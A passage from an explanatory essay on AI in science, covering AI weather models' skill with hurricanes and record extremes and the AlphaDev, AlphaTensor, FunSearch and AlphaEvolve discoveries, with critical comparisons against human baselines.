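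Official results for 2026 are not out yet. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports unofficial figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center and another co-author of the Nature paper. Up to early September, Google's model predicted storm paths five days ahead as much as 30 per cent more accurately than the official forecast. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecast, and a method that combines several models did better than both.

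Emergency planners need forecasts that are stable as well as accurate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path swung back and forth between updates, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Forecasters give up a little accuracy for stability because a city can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

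AI models also differ a great deal from one another. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AIFS predicted storm paths well in 2025 but was worse at predicting strength than a simple guess from past averages. ECMWF's physics model also showed little or no skill at predicting hurricane strength in the official figures. AIFS learned from that family of physics models, so it may have inherited the problem. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season, but so far it applies only to the single forecast.

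### Record heat, cold and wind

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model forecasts the most extreme weather, because such weather is rare. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on events more extreme than any in the ERA5 data for the same place and time of year from 1979 to 2017.

They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind of those 39 years. Any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. A March day therefore only had to be hotter than earlier March days in the same cell to set a heat record.

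In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so these counts are higher than the number of separate weather events. Even so, only about one in 1,100 temperature readings was a heat record, so a model could forecast all of them badly with hardly any effect on its average score.

The researchers compared HRES with GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and Fuxi, from a team in Shanghai. In ordinary weather, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES for most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But HRES beat all three on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days.

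The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and they underestimated record winds. They also predicted too few records. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit in each place. HRES also underestimated record heat and wind, but by much less.

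Scoring only the days when a record occurred can reward a model that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. The result was the same in 2018, and when the forecasts were tested against ECMWF's own analyses instead of ERA5. Some details of the test even favoured the AI models. For example, GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, so it may have learned from some weather beyond the 2017 limits.

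Blurring probably explains part of the underestimate. A model trained on squared error tends to predict the middle of the range of likely temperatures, and a record usually falls near one end. But blurring should be worst at long lead times, when that range is widest, and the AI models fell furthest behind at short ones. This suggests that they also have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret the result. However, they cite an earlier study in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

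The study did not test GenCast, WeatherNext 2 or either version of AIFS. Leonardo Olivetti, an Uppsala University researcher who was not involved in the study, calls the tested models an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Ensembles should reduce blurring, but most learn from the same historical data, so they may still struggle to extrapolate.

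Price and colleagues tested GenCast on heat that a place might see once in seven years. They imagined an official deciding whether to prepare for a heatwave when preparation costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent. By their measure, GenCast's forecasts had 1.9 times the economic value of ENS's in that case. But an event that happens every seven years will have occurred several times in 40 years of training data, so the test doesn't measure how GenCast handles record extremes. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's team is now testing the newer ensemble models.

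Until those results arrive, forecasters have good reason to keep running physics models, especially since the climate is warming and heat records already outnumber cold ones by about five to one. The failure on records is a limit of narrow AI, of the kind Aguirre concedes. But it is not evidence that forecasting needs general AI, because HRES, which did better, is also a specialised tool.

### What AI forecasts still take from physics models

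Most AI weather models depend on physics models for both the historical data they learn from and the analysis that starts each forecast. ECMWF says that its current AI ensemble, a typical example, was trained without using observations directly and starts each forecast from the physics system's estimate of the current weather. The very low computing figures for AI forecasts leave out the computing needed to produce that estimate.

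ECMWF saw the effects of this dependence in tests before it upgraded its physics system in May 2026. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started several AI models from the new system's analyses. The physics forecasts improved, but GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing AIFS became less accurate. All three had received extra training on ECMWF's recent analyses, which normally improves forecasts but makes a model more sensitive to changes in its input. Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet had not had this extra training, and their accuracy hardly changed.

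ECMWF had to retrain AIFS for the upgrade, using five months of trial data from the new physics system. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the retraining helped, but errors in Arctic surface temperature were still up to about 30 per cent larger than before when judged against the new analysis. Judged against actual measurements in the Arctic, the AI ensemble generally remained more accurate than the physics model.

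Google has reduced this dependence on physics models. WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, takes in live satellite images, makes a new forecast every hour and trains directly on measurements from weather stations. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) says that data from physics models arrive with a six-hour lag, which is a particular problem for rain and other weather that changes quickly. But WeatherNext 3 still uses a traditional analysis as well, so it too would lose part of its input if weather agencies switched off their physics models.

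## Checking how much AlphaTensor and AlphaDev improved on known algorithms

A computer can completely check the algorithms that AlphaTensor and AlphaDev find, whereas people can check the predictions of AlphaFold, GNoME and GraphCast only by experiment or observation. Nobody disputes that the algorithms work, but it is harder to determine how much better they are than known algorithms and whether finding them required AI.

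Both systems treat algorithm design as a game for one player and learn to play it by reinforcement learning.

### AlphaTensor's record

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and mathematicians have looked for similar savings in larger matrices ever since.

The rule for multiplying matrices of a given size corresponds to a three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor. AlphaTensor's game starts with this tensor, and each move subtracts a simple pattern that stands for one multiplication. AlphaTensor wins when only zeros remain and loses a point for each move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. Any sequence of moves that reaches zero is a correct algorithm.

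In October 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind announced that AlphaTensor had found a way to multiply 5 × 5 matrices with 96 multiplications, two fewer than the previous record. The method works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Within a week, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced the number to 95 by altering AlphaTensor's solution with a conventional search. AlphaEvolve later found better methods for several other matrix sizes.

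### How AlphaDev plays

Programs usually sort a long list by splitting it into smaller and smaller pieces. When a piece has only a few numbers left, many programs switch to a short routine written for exactly that many numbers. AlphaDev searches for better versions of these short routines.

AlphaDev writes its algorithms in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Most of these instructions copy or compare numbers held in registers, small storage slots inside the processor. A "conditional move" copies a number only if the last comparison had a particular result.

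Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, describe the game:

- **State:** the program so far, and what the registers and memory contain after it has run on a set of test lists.
- **Move:** add one instruction to the end of the program.
- **Reward:** points for putting the test lists in the right order, and a penalty for length or for measured running time.

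A neural network estimates which instructions are promising and how well the finished program will score, with separate estimates for correctness and speed. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead before each move, and the finished games become training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in much the same way. The developers also banned some pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row. Training took two days at most.

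Three numbers can come in only 13 different orders, counting ties, so the game can test every one. The instructions only compare and copy, so a routine that handles all 13 orders will sort any three numbers. Eight numbers can come in 545,835 orders, too many to test for every candidate. The developers proved that, for a restricted class of programs, testing the 256 lists of zeros and ones is enough.

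### The instruction that AlphaDev removed

The best human-designed routine for sorting three numbers had 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17. The listing below is a version from *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, by the programmer Justine (2023), rewritten in plainer notation. *A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers to sort, and P, Q, R and S are registers.

```
 1  P ← A
 2  Q ← B
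 3  R ← C
 4  S ← Q
 5  compare R with Q
 6  if R < Q:  S ← R
 7  if R < Q:  R ← Q     (S now holds the smaller of B and C)
 8  Q ← P
 9  compare R with P
10  if R < P:  Q ← R
11  if R < P:  R ← P     (R now holds the largest number)
12  P ← Q                (AlphaDev's version leaves this out)
13  compare Q with S
14  if Q ≥ S:  P ← S
15  if Q < S:  Q ← S
16  store P as the first number
17  store Q as the second number
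18  store R as the third number
```

P ends up with the smallest number even without line 12. Line 14 overwrites P whenever Q is at least as large as S, so line 12 can matter only when Q is smaller than S. At that point Q holds either *A* or the larger of *B* and *C*. S holds the smaller of *B* and *C*, so Q can be smaller than S only if it holds *A*. P has held *A* since line 1, so line 12 replaces *A* with *A*.

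With the list 1, 5, 3, for example, line 12 copies a 1 over a 1. With 4, 5, 3, it copies a 4 over a 4, and line 14 then replaces that 4 with a 3.

AlphaDev also cut the routine for five numbers from 46 instructions to 42. For four numbers it only matched the existing 28.

### What "up to 70% faster" refers to

LLVM is a widely used set of free programming tools that includes a standard library for C++. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) announced in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the new routines made the library's sorting code "up to 70% faster for shorter sequences and about 1.7% faster" for lists of more than 250,000 elements. Here, "70% faster" means that sorting takes 70 per cent less time. The largest savings were for lists of three to five numbers.

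The figures differ so much because sorting a long list consists mostly of splitting it. On the ARM chip where the overall saving was 1.7 per cent, the short routines themselves took 51 to 61 per cent less time, so they probably accounted for only about 3 per cent of the original running time.

As with any step in a longer process, the gain for a whole program depends on how much of its time goes on sorting. For a program that runs for an hour, the savings are:

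| Share of time spent sorting | Saved if all the lists have about five numbers (70%) | Saved if all the lists are very long (1.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 10% | 4 minutes 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 50% | 21 minutes | 31 seconds |

Few programs spend half their time sorting separate lists of five numbers, so the last column is closer to what most users could expect, though it still slightly overstates the gain. The paper's supplement reports results for lists of 262,144 elements on three chips with three types of number. They range from 2.8 per cent faster to 1.2 per cent slower, and average about 1 per cent faster. The developers estimate that computers run these routines trillions of times a day, so a 1 per cent gain is still worth having.

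### How the baseline enlarged the gain

The 70 per cent figure compares AlphaDev's routines with LLVM's old ones, which used branches. At a branch, the processor runs different instructions depending on a comparison. To save time, it predicts the result and starts work early, but when the numbers are in random order it often predicts wrongly and has to discard that work. Conditional moves avoid this problem because the processor runs the same instructions every time.

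Programmers knew long before AlphaDev that sorting networks could speed up the sorting of short lists. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that translates easily into code without branches. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) reported significant speed-ups from using such code to sort the short lists inside quicksort, a standard sorting method.

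Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement came from removing branches as well as from AlphaDev's new trick, but the announcement doesn't mention branches. For sorting four numbers, AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the known sorting network, yet the new library routine took 57 to 75 per cent less time than the old one, so that whole gain must have come from a technique people already had.

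The paper also includes a fairer comparison with human-designed sorting networks, for routines that sort lists of up to three, four or five numbers. AlphaDev's versions took 4 to 6 per cent less time.

The right baseline depends on the question. For LLVM users, the useful comparison is with the old code, and 70 per cent is a fair figure for very short lists. To measure what AI contributed, we have to compare the new code with the best method people already knew, which reduces the gain to around 5 per cent. Claims about AI in science are often based on the first kind of comparison, but readers may assume they measure AI's contribution. MatterGen's crystals raised the same issue, since they looked less impressive when compared with simple ion exchange.

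AlphaDev's largest gain outside sorting was in decoding a common data format, where its routine was about three times as fast as the human-written one. The same caution applies here, because the comparison was between a branchless routine and a human-written one with branches.

### When shorter code is faster

Measuring a program's speed takes much longer than counting its instructions, so AlphaDev sometimes used length in place of running time. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues test how well this works by calculating the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that running time rises in step with length, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means that longer programs tend to be faster.

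| Type of routine | Correlation between length and running time |
|---|---|
| Exactly 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 numbers, no branches | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Up to 3 numbers, with branches | 0.65 |
| Up to 4 numbers, with branches | −0.02 |
| Up to 5 numbers, with branches | −0.68 |

An extra instruction usually slows a program that has no branches, because the processor runs every instruction. Branches let the processor skip parts of a program, so a long program may contain a short path for the most common case. The developers therefore had to reward measured speed for routines with branches. They also rewarded it for a problem from a programming contest, where AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions and the human one had 13. AlphaDev's was still about 12 per cent quicker, because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

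Even for routines without branches, length is a rougher guide to speed than the first row suggests. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) generated all 5,602 of the shortest possible routines for sorting three numbers with the kinds of instruction AlphaDev used. The slowest took nearly twice as long as the fastest, although all had the same number of instructions.

### What went into LLVM

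Gelmi (2022) submitted the new routines to LLVM in January 2022, in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. Klauser (2022) added them that April, more than a year before DeepMind's announcement. The developers had translated AlphaDev's assembly code into C++ by hand. For sorting five numbers, they chose a version with 43 instructions over one with 42 because the resulting C++ was faster.

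A copy of LLVM's code from May 2026 still contains the routines. It uses AlphaDev's trick once when sorting three numbers and three times when sorting five, while the four-number routine is an ordinary sorting network. All three routines apply only to plain numbers in the usual ascending or descending order, so a program that sorts names or customer records still uses the older routines with branches.

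AlphaDev also produced a faster routine for hashing, which turns data into short codes so that a program can look it up quickly. Mankowitz and Michi report a 30 per cent gain for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released the routine in Abseil, its free C++ library.

### Simpler methods that did as well

Mankowitz and colleagues said they had proved by brute force that no program could sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. Seven weeks after the announcement, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented a program with 15 instructions and no branches, and another with 14 that uses a loop. Both use types of instruction that AlphaDev's game did not include. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed that 17 is the minimum for programs limited to AlphaDev's instructions.

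Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine, and AlphaDev's routine took 6 to 29 per cent longer than it in Neri's tests. Recent compilers turn the C++ routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's has.

Ullrich and Hack went further and replaced the learning system with a program that builds sorting routines one instruction at a time. The program tracks what each partial routine does to every possible order of the input. If two partial routines do the same thing, it keeps only one. It also drops any that have lost one of the numbers, and any that are too far behind the best at putting the list in order. It found a routine for sorting five numbers in 11 minutes on an ordinary notebook computer, whereas AlphaDev had needed about 1,050 minutes on Google's specialised AI chips.

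This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaDev. Ullrich and Hack designed their shortcuts specifically for sorting, and they knew from AlphaDev's results that shorter routines existed. Their method also does not handle routines with branches, on which AlphaDev did better than the random search its developers tried.

They then timed the best three-number routines from several sources, first alone and then as part of two standard methods for sorting longer lists:

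| Routine for three numbers | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Hack's search | 5.8 ms | 759 ms | 1,223 ms |
| Neri | 7.1 ms | 776 ms | 1,220 ms |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms | 787 ms | 1,297 ms |
| Handwritten, simple swaps | 6.6 ms | 778 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Handwritten, with branches | 27.7 ms | 829 ms | 1,362 ms |

AlphaDev's routine is about as fast as the simple handwritten one. The routine with branches takes four times as long as AlphaDev's when run alone, but only 5 per cent longer inside quicksort. Justine's own sorting function was slower with special routines for short lists, sorting 255 megabytes a second with them and 275 without.

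### Why the gain was small

AlphaDev had little room to improve on known sorting algorithms. Ullrich and Hack searched exhaustively for a shorter routine that sorts four numbers using the same kinds of instruction as AlphaDev, and proved that none exists. A general AI could not have found one either, so AlphaDev's small gain is not evidence that sorting needed a more general system.

Programmers could get larger gains by using modern processors' vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once. AlphaDev's game left these instructions out. Google's engineers had already used them to build a version of quicksort that ran at 1,155 megabytes a second on Justine's computer, more than four times as fast as Justine's own function.

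AlphaDev is a good example of tool AI as Aguirre describes it. It found a shortcut that experts had missed and that people could check completely before using. But people chose which instructions the game allowed, and that choice probably limited the result more than AlphaDev's skill at playing did.

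## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs, and what they found

AlphaDev could build programs only from the instructions its designers put into the game. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve aren't limited this way, because an LLM writes the changes and can use anything a programming language allows. Most of its changes are not improvements, so the evaluator has to pick out the few programs worth building on.

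The idea is older than LLMs. In genetic programming, a computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the best results. Researchers had to design the permitted changes by hand for each new problem, which is difficult. An LLM has learned from a vast amount of human code, so its changes are more likely to make sense.

### The loop

FunSearch's developers, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works. The user writes the evaluator and usually a skeleton, which is a working program with one part left open. In a packing problem, the skeleton keeps track of the items and bins, and the open part is the rule that chooses a bin. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

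1. It picks two programs from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and labels them versions 0 and 1. The prompt ends with the heading of an empty version 2.
3. The LLM writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of test cases. Programs that crash, run too long or give invalid answers are thrown out, and the rest join the database with their scores.

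The LLM does not learn during this process. FunSearch used Codey, a commercially available Google model for writing code, without training it further on the problems. FunSearch's developers regard the LLM as a source of varied, valid code with "occasionally interesting ideas".

A search like this can easily get stuck, because once the database fills up with variants of one fairly good program, the LLM will mostly produce more of them. FunSearch therefore divides its programs into groups, called islands, that develop independently. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each one with a top program from a surviving island.

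Within an island, programs that get the same score on every test case form a cluster. FunSearch chooses cluster *i* with probability

P<sub>i</sub> = exp(s<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub> / T)

where *s* is a cluster's score and *T* is a number called the temperature. With two clusters that score 10 and 9, a temperature of 1 gives the better one a 73 per cent chance, and a temperature of 0.25 gives it 98 per cent. The temperature falls as an island gains programs, then jumps back up and falls again. The search therefore alternates between trying a variety of programs and concentrating on the best.

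### Two rounds of a small search

Suppose we want a rule for packing items into bins that hold 10 units each. Items arrive one at a time, and we open a new bin only when an item doesn't fit in any open bin. The evaluator tries each rule on two lists of item sizes, (5, 7, 3, 5) and (6, 5, 2, 4, 3), and counts the bins used.

We start with a rule called first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with room. On the first list, the 5 and the 7 go into separate bins. The 3 goes into the first bin and leaves 2 units of space, so the last 5 needs a third bin. The second list also takes three bins, for a total of six.

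Suppose the LLM writes three new rules in round one. One crashes, and the evaluator rejects it. Another picks the fullest bin that still has room, a rule called best fit, and the last picks the emptiest bin. Both bring the total down to five, but they save a bin on different lists, so they go into different clusters.

In round two, the prompt contains these two rules, and the LLM combines them. The new rule puts each item in a bin it would fill exactly, if there is one, and otherwise in the emptiest bin. On the second list, the 6 and the 5 open two bins with 4 and 5 units left. The 2 fills neither exactly, so it goes into the emptier bin. This leaves 4 and 3 units free, which the last two items fill exactly.

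| Rule | Bins for list 1 | Bins for list 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit (start) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best fit (round one) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Emptiest bin (round one) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Exact fit, otherwise emptiest (round two) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each list adds up to 20 units, so no rule can use fewer than four bins. The LLM only had to make a small improvement occasionally on the programs it was shown, rather than solve the whole problem at once.

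### Cap sets, and why it helps to search for programs

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In this problem, a point is a list of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. With two digits there are nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Nobody knows the exact maximum for more than six digits.

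With eight digits there are 6,561 points and too many possible collections to check them all. FunSearch's skeleton adds points one by one, in order of priority, and skips any that would complete a line. The LLM writes only the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, compared with a previous record of 496, but only four of 140 runs found one that large.

A list of 512 points is hard to improve directly. But large cap sets tend to have regular patterns, and a few lines of code can describe a pattern that covers thousands of points. One related object that FunSearch found has 237,984 points, yet the program that generates it is only a few lines long. Searching through short programs therefore focuses on orderly solutions, which are often the best ones. The drawback is that asking an LLM for a program takes far more computation than changing one point in a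 list, so the search has to succeed with far fewer attempts.

People can also read a program and learn from it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one of FunSearch's programs treated 12 digits as four groups of three, which revealed a symmetry they had not known about. They then told FunSearch to look only for solutions with this symmetry, which made the search much smaller and let FunSearch handle more digits.

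This second search improved what mathematicians know about very large *n*. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like *C*<sup>n</sup>, and mathematicians have proved that the constant *C* is at most 2.756. FunSearch's first program raised the proven lower limit on *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the search for symmetric solutions raised it to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4 per cent of the gap between the two limits.

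The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted, because its contribution to mathematics was not unusually great and the technique did not look especially promising. The tiny change in the limits supports his first reason, but the second looks weaker now that AlphaEvolve has applied much the same technique to a wide range of problems.

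### FunSearch's packing rules

FunSearch also worked on the full version of the packing problem. The table gives the share of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, which a packer who cannot see the coming items usually can't reach:

| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, shortest lists | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard benchmark, longest lists | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
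| Simulated jobs, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Simulated jobs, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch developed its rule for the standard benchmark using only lists as long as the benchmark's shortest, but the rule did even better on longer lists. Like the last rule in the small example, it uses the fullest bin only when the item fits tightly. Otherwise it usually chooses a bin with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item will fill. First fit and best fit are simple rules for any kind of item, but FunSearch tailored its rules to the kind of list in each test, which helps someone who knows roughly what items to expect.

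The LLM wrote about a million programs to reach these results. In a typical run, 15 copies of the LLM wrote programs while 150 evaluators tested them on ordinary processors.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept the basic loop but removed many of its restrictions:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function of up to 10–20 lines, in Python | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
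| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Programs the LLM writes | Millions | Thousands |
| LLM | Small | The strongest available |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results, instructions and research papers |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. For long programs, the LLM writes only the passage to replace and its replacement. AlphaEvolve can also test programs in stages, so that a bad one fails an easy test before it uses hours of computing.

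AlphaEvolve's developers tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some of the gains were tiny. For one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper limit from 0.380926 to 0.380924. For another, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, it raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

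### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The most famous result of 2025 was AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, a problem AlphaTensor had also worked on. The school method takes 64. Strassen's method, applied to the four quarters of each matrix and then again within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaTensor had found a way to use 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Novikov and colleagues announced it as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years.

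AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that adjusts a set of numbers, little by little, to reduce the error. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve made this program much better, for example by adding random noise to keep the search from settling too early and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator then rounded the numbers and accepted only methods that were exactly right.

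One multiplication in 49 is a saving of about 2 per cent, but the saving compounds for larger matrices. A computer can split a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix into a 4 × 4 arrangement of blocks, then split each block the same way, for six levels in all. This takes (48/49)<sup>6</sup>, or about 88 per cent, of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs. This count leaves out additions, which also take time. The need for complex numbers was a more serious drawback. Multiplying two complex numbers takes several ordinary multiplications, which would have cancelled the gain for matrices of ordinary numbers.

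Mathematicians soon removed this drawback. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, converted AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one that uses only fractions. Their later version, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), has smaller rounding errors but needs slightly more operations. Both papers mention that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, though that method requires complex numbers. AlphaEvolve may therefore not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications, but its method led to the more useful version.

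AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all, but only matched it for 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices. People have also kept setting records without LLMs. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports 79 improvements from a conventional search.

### Savings in Google's data centres

Google's data centres have a packing problem of their own. Each job needs a certain amount of processing power and memory, and a scheduler has to choose a machine for it. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the spare processing power goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule, using a simulator with past records of Google's workloads as its evaluator. It found this one:

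score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the processing power that the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* is the same ratio for memory. The scheduler picks the machine with the highest score. If a job would take a fifth of machine A's free processing power and a fifth of its free memory, machine A's score is −(0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1) = −2.4. If the same job would take a fifth of machine B's free processing power but four fifths of its free memory, machine B's score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The job goes to machine A, so machine B isn't left with free processors but too little memory to use them.

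Google now uses the rule in all its data centres. According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources that would otherwise be wasted. Google preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it.

AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the family of LLMs it runs on, by an average of 23 per cent. This cut overall training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that the part had accounted for about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve took days to make an improvement that would normally take Google's engineers months.

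### The study of 67 problems

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of what AlphaEvolve can and cannot do in mathematics. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average, so the team could try many more problems than if it had tailored a method to each one.

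For most problems, the team used what it calls search mode. The LLM writes a program that looks for a solution, and the program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow and expensive reply from the LLM can then lead to millions of trials that each take little computation. This largely makes up for the extra computation needed to search for programs instead of searching for solutions directly. It also lets AlphaEvolve use different methods at different stages, since early programs tend to make large changes and later ones make fine adjustments. However, the winning search programs are hard to interpret.

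On one problem, AlphaEvolve and human researchers overtook each other in turn. The goal was to find a function that makes a certain ratio as large as possible, and the record was 0.88922. AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two researchers, Boyer and Li, independently reached 0.901564 with methods that follow the slope of the score. The AlphaEvolve team then ran the system for longer. It also found that these methods worked well, combined them with other tricks and reached 0.961.

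Generalizer mode has the harder goal of finding a program that solves the problem for every size. The evaluator tests each program on a range of sizes and averages the scores. The team often got better results by giving AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small sizes, which seemed to help it find the underlying pattern.

The problem of overlapping thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible shows the difference between the two modes. In search mode, AlphaEvolve took one or two hours to beat a well-known construction by the mathematician Keich for particular numbers of triangles. In generalizer mode, its programs did worse than Keich's construction when there were many triangles. AlphaEvolve produced competitive programs in this mode only after the team suggested his construction as a starting point.

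### From a pattern to a checked proof

Generalizer mode's most striking result was on the finite-field Kakeya problem. In three dimensions, the problem uses a grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number and a line that leaves one side re-enters on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every possible direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible.

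AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds small Kakeya sets for many different primes. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a version of Gemini designed for long reasoning, which worked out a formula for the size of the sets and a proof:

size = p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

The formula holds for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 13, the set has 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The team checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

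The new formula matches the best earlier result in its first two terms and improves only the small remainder, so the mathematical gain is slight. How the systems worked together is more interesting, because they went from a pattern in examples to a computer-checked proof while people mainly passed results between them.

This worked only in three dimensions. In four, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, an advanced topic in number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team had to check it by hand. AlphaEvolve's construction was also very close to one that mathematicians had already published, although the team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper.

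People did more of the work on Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve found a promising but complicated construction that was hard for Deep Think to analyse. The team simplified it by hand and found a better one, which became the basis of a separate paper by Tao.

### How much the user's knowledge matters

Even a small hint could change the outcome. In a two-dimensional version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve at first fell well short of the best known construction. When the team reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve how small a set was possible, but not how to build one, it immediately did much better and eventually matched the known result.

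AlphaEvolve needed a more specific hint for another problem, which is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some limit. On the measure that mathematicians use, where lower is better, the record was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat this without help, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for a known family of such sets.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it than when a non-expert did. They concluded that it is good at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to work out. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

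### Google DeepMind's own figures for 2026

In May 2026 the company reviewed AlphaEvolve's first year in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). These are some of its main figures:

| Use | Improvement, according to the company |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
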